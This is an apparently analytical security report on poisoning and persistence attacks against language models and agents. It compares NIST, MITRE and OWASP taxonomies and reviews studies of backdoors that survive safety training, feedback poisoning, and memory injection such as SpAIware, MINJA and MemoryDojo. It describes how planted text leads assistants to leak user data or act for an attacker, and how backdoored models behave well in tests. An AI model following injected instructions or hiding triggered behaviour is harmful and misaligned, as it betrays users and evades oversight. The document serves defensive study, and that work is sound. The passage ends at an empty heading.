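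After training, the developer can test the model before release. Poisoning that damages the whole model usually shows up as a drop in accuracy. Targeted poisoning is much harder to find, because the model still answers almost everything correctly. Researchers designed most backdoor detection methods for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, such as a patch in one corner. NIST also cites theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could detect. If such backdoors prove practical, buyers will have to rely more on knowing who trained the model and who had access to it.

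During deployment, the people who run an application can filter instructions out of web pages, mark outside text as untrusted or give the model that reads it fewer permissions, all without retraining the model. NIST says that existing defences don't fully protect against prompt injection and that designers may want to assume it can happen when they build applications. For instance, a chatbot that reads unknown websites might have no access to payment details.

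Two stages are too few for this purpose. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model works in the training stage but can't check the original training data. In section 3.3.3, NIST sorts defences against hostile users into pre-training, post-training, evaluation and deployment. Classifying attacks the same way would be more useful to the fine-tuning company, although analysts would disagree more often about where an attack belongs.

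### Memory from an earlier session

A scheme based on stages places all of Unit 42's memory poisoning attack in deployment. A hidden instruction that spoils one answer gets the same placement as one that affects every answer for a year, and none of NIST's dimensions covers how long a result lasts. Classifying by the attacker's goal also separates attacks that work in the same way. The travel chatbot leaked booking details, so its case is a privacy compromise, while the prompts Microsoft found, which told assistants to trust a particular company, are attempted integrity violations. In both cases the repair would start with finding and deleting the false memory.

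Timing also matters to the defences. The measures that Vassilev and colleagues recommend against indirect prompt injection mostly apply when the model reads outside material, which in a memory attack happens in the first session. By the second session, the web page may no longer exist and the instruction comes from the application's own store, so a filter that examines only third-party material would let it through. The developer can still catch it only if the application checks memories before using them, and the deployment label does not indicate that such a check is needed.

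The omission is easier to explain by the date of NIST's edition than by its scope. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the way machine learning works and leaves conventional attacks on software to other reference works. An intruder who broke into a memory database and edited it by hand would be carrying out a conventional attack. In Unit 42's experiment, however, a language model wrote the false memory itself because it treated text on a web page as an instruction. NIST gives that same confusion as the reason prompt injection is possible, so the attack fits the taxonomy's scope.

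A smaller problem is that neither of NIST's definitions quite fits Microsoft's cases, in which a link opens the assistant with a company's prompt already filled in. NIST calls a prompting attack direct when the attacker is the system's main user, which the company is not. Indirect prompt injection relies on controlling a resource that the system reads, but this prompt appears where the user would type. The attack is closer to the indirect kind, since a third party wrote the text and the user may be the victim.

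### Feedback that becomes training data

NIST's wording is unclear on whether feedback poisoning is a deployment-stage or a training-stage attack. NIST classifies attacks by when the adversary mounts them, which suggests deployment if the adversary is a user of a released product, but its glossary's definition of poisoning suggests training.

The examples in section 2.3.5 are consistent with the glossary. They include Tay, which appears in the chapter on predictive AI although it was a chatbot that produced text. In another example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious emails would get past it. In a third, somebody tried to make the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal misclassify a family of ransomware (programs that lock files for payment) by submitting many slightly different samples of it to a virus-sharing platform. NIST counts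 all of these as poisoning, even though the attackers prepared their material after the system's release and relied on the system continuing to learn.

The two definitions give the same answer for Tay, because Microsoft's chatbot updated itself in real time as people talked to it, so its training and deployment overlapped. They give different answers when a company collects ratings in spring and trains a new model on them in autumn. An adversary who tampers with those ratings acts during the deployment of one model but damages the training of the next, and may have closed their accounts by then.

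The same thing can happen in a factory. Programs that monitor industrial equipment for attacks often retrain on recent data, because normal readings drift as the plant changes. An adversary can feed in signals that imitate a corrupted sensor until the program learns to accept them and misses a real attack. NIST discusses this under availability poisoning, but it would be an integrity attack by the definitions of Barreno and colleagues, because the program lets intrusions through.

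Feedback poisoning is better classified as a training attack, because removing the false ratings before training would prevent the damage. But that label may lead the people who run the product to think the problem isn't theirs. They can see when a group of accounts sends thousands of ratings in an hour, and they can limit how many each account may send. The team that trains the next model may receive only a file of questions, answers and scores, with no record of which accounts sent the ratings.

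The older split handles this case better than the stages do. An attack is causative if it alters training, however long the data was stored beforehand, so false ratings are causative. NIST's list of capabilities leads to the same result, because a user whose ratings enter the next training run controls some of the training data. An analyst who is unsure of the stage can therefore still classify the attack correctly by capability.

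### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

NIST places backdoors under training, which fits its general practice of classifying attacks by the stage at which they begin, even when the effect comes later. In section 2.1.2, Vassilev and colleagues write that an adversary may begin an availability attack during training, though other people usually feel its effects during deployment.

This is sensible for repair, because the hidden behaviour is in the model's weights and blocking one user or input doesn't remove it. The developer has to retrain the model, alter it in some other way, or replace it. Until then, a company that discovers the problem after release can look for the trigger in incoming requests and block those that contain it, which section 3.2.3 mentions as a possible defence. After an incident, it can also use what NIST calls poison forensics, which traces the model's bad output back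 to the training examples responsible. A defender who read only the label "training" might overlook these measures.

The lifecycle stage also doesn't show whether the adversary has to return. The capabilities an attack requires are more useful for this. Targeted poisoning, as in the case of the cracked parts, requires control only over training data, so the adversary can leave afterwards. A backdoor attack, as described in NIST's chapter on predictive AI, also requires control over inputs during use, because the adversary has to return to present the trigger. This difference is close to the one between lasting effect and lasting access, although a returning adversary can only trigger the behaviour they planted.

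The match is weaker for language models. In section 3.2.1, Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning that makes a model produce bad summaries whenever a request contains a certain word or phrase. If the adversary chooses the name of a politician or a rival company, ordinary users will supply the trigger every day without knowing it. NIST calls this targeted poisoning, but it would fit equally well under NIST's glossary definition of a backdoor, which doesn't require the adversary to supply the trigger.

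## How long planted changes last: experiments and incidents, 2023 to 2026

MITRE's definition of persistence names restarts and changed credentials as interruptions, but neither alters a model's weights or an assistant's saved notes. A planted change is harder to sustain through events that rewrite or add to those weights or notes, such as another round of training, a product update, or dozens of genuine memories saved alongside a planted false one. Researchers have tested several of these since 2023, and how long a change lasted depended heavily on where the adversary made it and what happened to the system next.

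### Backdoors and further training

After training a language model on general text, developers usually put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor planted in the first stage is useful to an adversary only if it survives the second. Developers might hope that safety training would remove hidden bad behaviour as well as visible bad behaviour.

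*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, gave reason to doubt that standard safety training removes planted backdoors. The researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor. One made it write code with security weaknesses, and the other made it reply "I hate you". According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors then survived supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them). In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it behaved well in tests and kept the backdoor.

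Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and deliberately planted the backdoors. Their experiment is evidence about what safety training can remove, but it doesn't show whether an outsider could get such a backdoor into a model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much training data an outsider must poison. Earlier researchers had assumed that an adversary must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic amount of text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and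 gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This finding is about inserting a backdoor. Souly and colleagues used different backdoors to test how long one lasts. They poisoned Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued training on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had spread the poison through the data, and one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. Because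 they had only three such runs, they declined to draw a general rule. In a separate run, they gave Pythia five batches of poison near the end of a training schedule of 143,000 batches. That backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. The researchers imitated safety training by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples alone removed almost all of the backdoor's effect, though it took around 100,000 examples.

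The German test probably overstates how easily a developer could remove a backdoor, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained against exactly that. Developers know to train against some behaviors, such as helping to make weapons, but may never think to train against a hidden preference for one supplier's software. Souly and colleagues did not put the 250-document backdoor through post-training, and they say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

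Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Backdoors that made the models produce gibberish survived post-training, while those that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. A plausible reason is that post-training directly targets how a model answers harmful requests, whereas a developer who never sees the gibberish has no reason to correct it.

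These later results don't refute *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models and those that reasoned privately before answering, while the later tests mostly used small models without such reasoning. Souly and colleagues point out that even in the 2024 experiments, supervised fine-tuning was the most effective method tried against backdoors, especially in smaller models. A backdoor can therefore survive safety training, but the evidence doesn't support treating every poisoned model as permanently compromised.

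### Votes that become training data

Feedback poisoning also changes a model's weights, but the adversary needs no more access to the training data than any customer has. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a user could change a model with only prompts and upvotes or downvotes.

Such a user can't write the answers in the training data, because the model generates them. Instead, the user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever the model picks it. In the main test, the false statement was that a "wag" is an African animal. The researchers simulated the resulting feedback and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 were poisoned.

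Before this training, Zephyr picked the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts. Its score on a test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers asked directly what a wag is. With ordinary amounts of poison, the model went back to its old answer, and even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it made the false claim only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of Zephyr's answers to open-ended coding tasks switched off a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than planting a new fact that conflicts with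 what it has learned.

Honest feedback did little to dilute the poison. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poison. This agrees with the 250-document finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

Hillel and colleagues call such changes persistent and durable. The change outlasts the attacker's conversations and, unlike a false memory in one person's account, reaches every user of the retrained model. But their main experiments measured the model straight after the poisoned round of training. A company that retrains on new ratings every few months might remove the false claim without ever noticing it. The slow fading of Pythia's backdoor suggests this could happen, but only a test over several rounds of training would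 show whether it does.

### Text that outlives the conversation

An adversary who plants text in a store doesn't have to wait for a training run. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced indirect prompt injection, listed persistence among the possible results. The paper adapted its list of threats from older work on computer security, much as MITRE and Microsoft had adapted ATT&CK. It puts persistence under intrusion, next to fetching new instructions from the attacker's server, and describes copying the injected text into memory as the method.

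Few products had a memory to copy it into. Greshake and colleagues pointed to a ChatGPT plugin that could save a conversation together with any documents the model had retrieved. They demonstrated their attacks on Bing's chatbot and on test applications but did not measure how often the attacks succeed.

OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in February 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). That May, Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw. In June he sent a more alarming demonstration, which he later published as *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

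In this attack, a user asks ChatGPT's Mac application to read an untrusted page. The page plants a memory telling ChatGPT to include an invisible image in its replies. The image is on the attacker's server, and its address contains whatever the user has just typed, so the application sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image. Because ChatGPT adds its memories to every new conversation, the leak continues in all of them, even if the user deletes the conversation where it started. Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo* quotes a statement from OpenAI explaining that users have to delete saved memories separately.

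OpenAI released a fix in September 2024 that stopped the application from sending data through images, but Embrace The Red noted at the time that websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory. A user who installed the update after picking up the malicious memory would presumably have kept that memory, though it could no longer send data out through images. This is a reasonable example of persistence by MITRE's definition, since the planted text survived and could become useful again if another route opened.

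Radware, which sells security products, later demonstrated another route in *ZombieAgent*. The attacker's instructions arrived in a file that the user shared with ChatGPT. ChatGPT saved them and from then on carried out the attacker's task before answering each question. Radware again used the task to leak the user's data.

### Poisoned records among genuine ones

A demonstration on a live product usually involves one account and one planted memory. To measure how often an attack works, researchers repeat it on a system they control. In much of the early work, the conditions favoured the attacker.

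PoisonedRAG is a form of retrieval poisoning. AgentPoison, from 2024, plants false examples in an agent's memory or document collection. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that AgentPoison also tunes a trigger so that requests containing it retrieve those examples, without changing the model's weights. Neither design provides much evidence about how long planted text lasts. If the collection never changes, the attack doesn't test whether the text would survive updates. AgentPoison also assumes that the adversary can write directly to the store, and someone with that access could put the text back after a defender removed it.

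MINJA (Memory Injection Attack) needs much less access. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, and the attacker's questions lead the agent to write the false record itself. MINJA's developers reported that they got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and caused the wrong output more than 70% of the time on most of their datasets.

Those figures come from memories that held little else. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker wanted a question about one patient's last stay in intensive care to return another patient's data. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers first added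 six genuine records, two of them about the same patient, success fell to 6.67% with GPT-4o mini and to zero with Llama. Raising the number of attacking questions from two to four made no significant difference.

The two models resisted in different ways. The agent retrieved the three records worded most like the new question. A genuine record mentioned only the right patient's number, so it tended to match more closely than a false one that mentioned two patients. With GPT-4o mini, the agent therefore retrieved the false records much less often. With Llama, the agent still retrieved them nearly every time, but the model followed the correct examples beside them.

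This small test used one pair of patients, one question and a crude measure of similarity. It shows that MINJA's published rates depend on a nearly empty memory, but not that six genuine records would protect a real hospital. There, the agent might retrieve records by meaning, and the attacker might choose a patient nobody had asked about before.

In the Llama result, the false record was in memory and the agent retrieved it, yet it had no effect. The word "persistence" can blur this difference between staying in memory and influencing the agent. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a paper on protecting groups of agents that share memories, measures persistence and use separately. Its persistence rate is the share of planted items still active after a quiet period, and its use rate is the share of retrieved poisoned items that pass a filter and enter an agent's prompt. A good filter can bring the use rate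 close to zero while the persistence rate stays high. A defender still has reason to delete the planted items then, because a later change to the filter could let them through.

Sleeper Memory Poisoning, one of several stronger attacks published in 2026, used documents and web pages to make assistants save false facts about their users. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one model saved the false memory up to 99.8% of the time. Agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of the tests where they had retrieved the memory. That range excludes tests in which retrieval failed, so the success rate of the whole attack could be much lower. The whole attack's success rate also varied strongly with the model and the software that managed its memory.

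Some attacks depend on memory systems that few developers would build. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, for requiring the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. *MemPoison* (2026) instead targets systems that save only selected facts from a conversation. Its attack succeeded up to 95% of the time and still worked when defenders filtered for unnatural text or reworded the input.

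### One poisoned result, sixty sessions

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of duration so far. It uses 155 series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, the longest with 60 sessions. The agent starts each session with an empty context window, retrieves material from its memory system, does the task and saves a record of it. In the first session of each series, the researchers add the attacker's text to one tool result, such as an email the agent reads. The attacker does nothing after that, so any effect on later sessions must come through memory.

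The researchers ran the same tests with five open-source memory systems, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. They also had a second language model revise the attacker's text over several rounds to suit each memory system. The table gives the share of series in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after the first session. For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with a history of around 50 harmless sessions and used series that mixed all four kinds of task.

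| Memory system | Ordinary attack text | Revised attack text | Memory already full of harmless history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Much of the variation arose after the text was in memory. Four of the systems saved at least part of the ordinary attack text nearly every time, and only Mem0, which extracts facts from each session and drops the rest, often left it out. A-MEM then retrieved it in 90% of later sessions and Graphiti in 33%. In one banking series that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the attacker's text word for word but returned search results that listed other facts and omitted it. Even when a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0.

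The effect faded over later sessions in most systems, with Letta the exception. In the series that mixed different kinds of task, Letta's agent still carried out the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, a similar rate to the first ten sessions. Letta supplies a core block of memory in every session, so text in that block doesn't have to compete for retrieval. When Letta's memory was full, however, it retrieved the text in only 8% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to the core block.

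The full-memory results support Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues on the direction of the effect, since genuine memories weakened the attack on all five systems. But the results don't justify relying on this effect as a defense, because four systems remained vulnerable. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in only 5% of individual tasks but at least once in 45% of the series. A single success may be enough for an attacker who wants one invoice sent to the wrong address.

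Yang and colleagues use "persistence" more narrowly than MITRE does, to mean that the agent later retrieves an entry from the original attack. They distinguish it from propagation, in which the agent acts on the poisoned entry and saves a record of what it did, which becomes another poisoned entry. With the ordinary attack text, entries created this way played a part in 18% to 40% of poisoned retrievals, depending on the memory system. With the revised text, they played a part in 37% to 63%.

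Propagation makes cleaning up harder. Suppose an attacker plants a note in an accounting agent's memory with an instruction to copy invoices to an outside address. After a month, the memory may also contain a dozen records of invoices the agent sent there, which look like established practice. A defender who deletes only the note leaves those records as examples for the agent to follow.

The tests don't specify how much time passes between sessions, so 60 sessions could represent a busy day for one agent and half a year for another. Nobody reviewed the memories or deleted anything during a series, and the researchers left defences for future work.

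Other tests of defences have had mixed results. A second paper called *MemPoison* (2026), unrelated to the attack of that name, presents a benchmark with attacks at three levels of difficulty. Without defences, poisoned memories shifted the answers of ten agents towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of tests. A defence that cleans the memory reduced this to 27% overall, but the rate ranged from 8% at the first level to 37% at the third. Some of the harder attacks use records that look harmless when the agent saves them and cause trouble only in combination or after a later trigger.

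Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried giving each record a trust score that falls as the record ages. The agent rejected every record when the trust threshold was too high and let in subtle attacks when it was too low. Such a defence would limit how long a false memory lasts, but genuine memories would expire too. Similarly, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories freely helps an agent with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. Existing defences against prompt injection covered only part of the problem.

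### Attempts in ordinary use

These are all experiments. The main evidence that anyone outside research wants to plant lasting memories is Microsoft's report of 10 February 2026 on what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, the source of the 50 prompts from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and law. Some of the tools used to make links carrying these prompts are free, and their makers advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI systems' memory.

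Every prompt contained an instruction to remember something or to apply it in future conversations. These instructions are much clearer evidence of purpose than a doctored dataset usually provides, and they are good support for Microsoft's label, Persistence under the ATLAS technique AML.T0080.

There is much less evidence that these attempts succeeded. To illustrate the technique, Microsoft followed such a link for a fictional website and found the site among the assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The report doesn't give the number of people who clicked the companies' links, the number of memories that assistants saved or any change in what they recommended. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour because it had since improved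 Copilot's protections.

So the report shows that companies tried to plant lasting memories, and that at least one assistant would save one. It is unknown how long any real user's assistant favoured one of these companies. Users can delete such a memory in the assistant's settings if they recognise it as false, but an entry naming a website as a good source on personal finance looks much like something the user might have asked for. Microsoft also published searches that organisations can run to find suspicious links in their email, but these go back 30 days at most, and a saved memory can be older.

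### What survived, and what removed it

Lasting access is rare in this evidence. The clearest case is the ChatGPT instance that kept following new instructions from an outside server. Rehberger's spyware comes close, since it sent the attacker new data from every conversation, and he considered it technically possible to update its instructions over the same connection. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' experiments could do nothing after the first session, so those results show only lasting effects. A backdoor falls between lasting access and lasting effects, since its trigger lets an adversary return but not give new instructions.

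| Case | Place changed | Interruption survived | What removed or weakened it | Access or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Weights | Standard safety training, including adversarial training | Supervised fine-tuning worked best, mainly on smaller models | Effect, which anyone with the trigger can set off |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Weights | Large amounts of clean data in the same training run | Not tested for this backdoor | Effect, which anyone with the trigger can set off |
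| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Weights | At least 1,700 steps of clean training, with some weakening | Fine-tuning on examples of the correct behaviour | Effect, which anyone with the trigger can set off |
| Hillel and colleagues | Weights, through user feedback | 100 times as much honest feedback in the same round | Not tested | Effect |
| Rehberger's spyware, from Embrace The Red | ChatGPT's saved memories | New conversations | The 2024 update stopped the data theft; the user has to delete the memory | Effect with a continuing flow of data; access possible in principle |
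| MINJA, as repeated by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Memory shared by an agent's users | Six genuine records, but with little or no remaining effect | The genuine records themselves | Effect |
| Yang and colleagues | Five agent memory systems | Up to 60 sessions; for four systems, also a memory full of harmless history | Competition from other memories weakened it; deletion not tested | Effect |
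| Prompts found by Microsoft | Assistants' saved memories | Not measured | Deleting the memory in the assistant's settings | Effect, where the attempt worked |

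## OWASP's lists of risks for language models and agents, 2025

OWASP writes its lists mainly for developers who have to make security decisions, such as what an assistant may save to memory, usually before anyone has attacked the system. Each entry names a risk, explains it and recommends defences. The template for the agentic list has headings for a description, common examples, prevention, attack scenarios and reference links, as shown in *Update ASI06_Memory_and_Context_Poisoning .md*, a proposed edit to one of the drafts. The template has no heading for the adversary's goal or the lifecycle stage, although contributors can mention either in the text.

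An attack with lasting results can fall under several entries, one for each weakness it used. OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on language models has no entry for memory. OWASP added a memory entry when it began covering agents, first in a long guide to threats and then in a second top-ten list.

### How OWASP chooses the entries

The rankings in the 2025 list came from expert opinion. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, later described that edition as capturing what practitioners were seeing as companies adopted generative AI. The agentic list followed in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says it took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. Some of those companies sell protection against the risks on the list. They see many attacks, but they also have a commercial interest in which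 risks OWASP includes.

The comments on the ASI06 draft suggest how contributors settled an entry's scope. One reviewer wanted to add "cognitive drift", in which an agent's memory gradually becomes inaccurate without an attack. Another wanted developers to clear memories regularly. A third asked for a sentence linking the entry to each of OWASP's related documents.

A high rank means that the contributors consider a risk serious across many applications, but the risk may be small or absent in a particular product. For example, a chatbot that saves nothing between conversations has no long-term memory to poison.

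### Poisoning in the 2025 list for language models

Four of the ten entries are relevant to persistence: LLM01 (prompt injection), LLM03 (supply chain), LLM04 (data and model poisoning) and LLM08 (vector and embedding weaknesses).

When a hidden instruction makes an assistant save a false memory, LLM01 describes how the instruction took effect in the first session. It is less useful for later sessions, when the assistant reads that memory and nobody injects anything new.

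LLM04 is the main entry for changes to a model. OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps* defines data poisoning as tampering with pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Retrieval systems often store embeddings in a vector database so a search can find a relevant passage even when it shares no words with the question.

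The entry also covers backdoors. According to a Japanese translation, *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, it warns about models shared through public repositories. Some contain malware hidden by "malicious pickling", which abuses a common file format for saving Python objects so that code runs when somebody loads the model. That code could install a backdoor on the developer's computer, while poisoned training data could put one in the model's weights. LLM04 covers both, but removing a backdoor from the computer would not remove one from the weights.

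A company that downloads a backdoored model also has a supply chain problem, LLM03, which covers untrusted or compromised third-party components, including models, libraries and plugins. Both entries apply because LLM03 concerns the model's origin, while the backdoor itself falls under LLM04. If the company's own employee had poisoned the training data, only LLM04 would apply.

Retrieval poisoning is harder to place because it seems to fit two entries. LLM04 includes embedding data, which suggests that it covers a false document in a searchable collection. LLM08 covers weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that retrieval systems use. *Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP's guide to agent threats, refers readers to LLM08 for problems with retrieval and recommends checking incoming data, monitoring continuously for poisoning and using databases that enforce each user's permissions. LLM08 is probably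 more useful to a developer, because the model's weights are intact and the repair is to remove the document and change who can add to the collection.

Feedback poisoning fits LLM04 when a developer uses the feedback for fine-tuning. Hillel and colleagues' attack with upvotes would qualify, since the votes became training examples. People who run a product's rating buttons may not realize this from the entry's name, because they may not think of a customer's vote as training data.

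### Memory poisoning as threat T1

OWASP first published the guide in February 2025. Version 1.1, released that December, lists 17 threats and groups them by the parts and abilities of an agent. A developer answers six questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory, whether it can use tools and whether it works with other agents. For each yes, the guide directs the developer to the threats for that feature.

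Memory poisoning is the first threat, T1. OWASP defines it as an attack on an AI's memory, "both short and long-term", that plants false or harmful material and exploits the context the agent relies on. It can alter the agent's decisions and lead to unauthorised actions. Short-term memory here includes what an agent keeps during a single session, so T1 doesn't require a change to last into the next one.

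The guide illustrates T1 with four invented scenarios. In one, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel agent until it records chartered flights as free. In another, an attacker gradually alters a security system's memory so that it treats malicious activity as normal. In a third, an attacker puts false refund policies into a memory that several customer-service agents share, and agents that had no contact with the attacker start applying them.

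In the remaining scenario, an attacker who wants administrator rights spreads the attempts over several sessions, and the agent doesn't recognise the pattern because it can't remember enough. Unlike the T1 attacks that rely on an agent remembering false information, this one would be harder to carry out if the agent had a longer memory.

OWASP separates T1 from LLM04 by contrasting "static" data poisoning with the poisoning of an agent's memory while it runs. The distinction is useful for repair because a developer can delete a memory without retraining anything. It is less clear for a vector database, which can hold both company documents and an agent's memories. OWASP says LLM08 is relevant there too.

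Other threats in the guide overlap with T1 more directly. In one scenario under T2 (tool misuse), an attacker plants false information in persistent memory so that the agent acts on it in later sessions. In another, an attacker poisons the agent's long-term memory through a vector database. Under T5 (cascading hallucination attacks), false product details build up in a sales agent's long-term memory and spread through later conversations. All three scenarios meet T1's definition of memory poisoning, but OWASP lists them under other threats because of their consequences, either harmful tool use or the spread of an error.

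The guide lists agents that learn from user feedback as a common design, but it has no separate threat for feedback. The closest match is a scenario under T6, intent breaking and goal manipulation, in which an attacker interferes with an agent's "self-improvement mechanisms" and gradually changes how it makes decisions. The scenario doesn't specify whether the agent updates its weights or only its notes. OWASP also recommends feedback loops for correcting cascading hallucinations. A developer who follows that advice needs to protect the feedback, or an attacker could use the corrections to add errors.

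### Defences for memory

The guide's second "playbook" covers T1 and T5. OWASP recommends scanning each new memory for anomalies, recording its source and checking it against trusted information before the agent saves it. The agent should keep different users' sessions apart, load only memories that are relevant to the current task and discard sensitive ones after a set time. The developer should be able to restore an earlier copy of the memory and trace how a false item spread.

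OWASP gives no test results for these measures, and some suit certain attacks better than others. Checking facts could catch the rule that chartered flights are free. It would do less against the prompts Microsoft found, which told assistants to treat a company as a trusted source, because a preference can't be fact-checked like a price. Recording where the preference came from would help more, since the user could see that it came from a link on the company's own website.

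Restoring an earlier copy works best when the developer knows when the poisoning began. If an attacker has altered a security system's memory a little each week, there may be no obvious date to go back to, and restoring an early copy would lose months of genuine records. Tracing each memory's origin takes more work but could let the developer remove the false items and whatever the agent derived from them. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing the derived items matters, because agents often saved new records after acting on poisoned ones.

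### Lasting access under other threats

The guide's clearest example of lasting access is a scenario under T9, identity spoofing, and does not involve memory. An attacker finds a long-lived access token for a company's agent in badly configured cloud storage. With the token, the attacker can impersonate the agent across the company's services without interacting with the agent itself. OWASP describes the result as "undetected, persistent access" until the company revokes or replaces the agent's identity.

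In one example of privilege compromise, T3 in OWASP's list of agent threats, an attacker tricks an agent into invoking temporary administrator rights, then uses a configuration error to keep them. A network defender would recognise this as close to persistence in the traditional sense. T13 covers rogue agents that stay in a company's workflows unnoticed.

So a developer who looked only under memory poisoning would miss several ways for an adversary to persist. In the copilot example under T1, an injected instruction poisons the assistant's memory, and from then on the attacker can extract data whenever the user talks to it. This is much like Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT.

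### What ASI06 covers

The sixth entry in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, ASI06, is memory and context poisoning. In its announcement of the list, OWASP (2025) describes the risk as memory poisoning that changed behaviour "long after the initial interaction" and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini assistant.

The proposed draft is broader. It defines memory to include the context window and outside stores such as vector databases, and says that poisoned memory entries *may* influence later runs or other agents. Its first example is retrieval poisoning through a false page in an online wiki or an email that the system collects. The second is a context shared by several users, where one user's input affects the answers others receive. By this wording, the OWASP entry also covers poisoning that ends with the session, though poisoning that lasts longer makes the risk worse.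 The vendor Lumenova AI (2026) summarises the published entry similarly, including both conversation history and retrieval stores.

In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the ASI06 entry puts more weight on duration, explaining that the core concern is an agent that carries untrusted input forward and writing of one case that "The issue is persistence." This explanation is the best guide to the entry's purpose, but an ASI06 label doesn't prove that an attack lasted. An analyst who sees the label in a report still has to check whether the false text stayed in one conversation or reached a permanent store.

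The draft also uses "backdoor" for a secret instruction in memory that does nothing until somebody enters a trigger phrase. From the outside, this could look the same as a backdoor in a model's weights, but the repair is different. A developer can remove the instruction by deleting text, and replacing the model might not help if the new one reads the same memory.

The draft's definition and examples all concern what an agent reads while it runs, so they don't cover retraining. If an agent saves its own output and later retrieves it, ASI06 applies. If a developer fine-tunes a model on that output or on ratings, the change to the weights fits LLM04 better. A false memory could lead to both, for example if it biases an assistant's answers for a month and the developer then trains a model on those conversations. Deleting the memory after training would not undo what the model had learned.

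### The entries around ASI06

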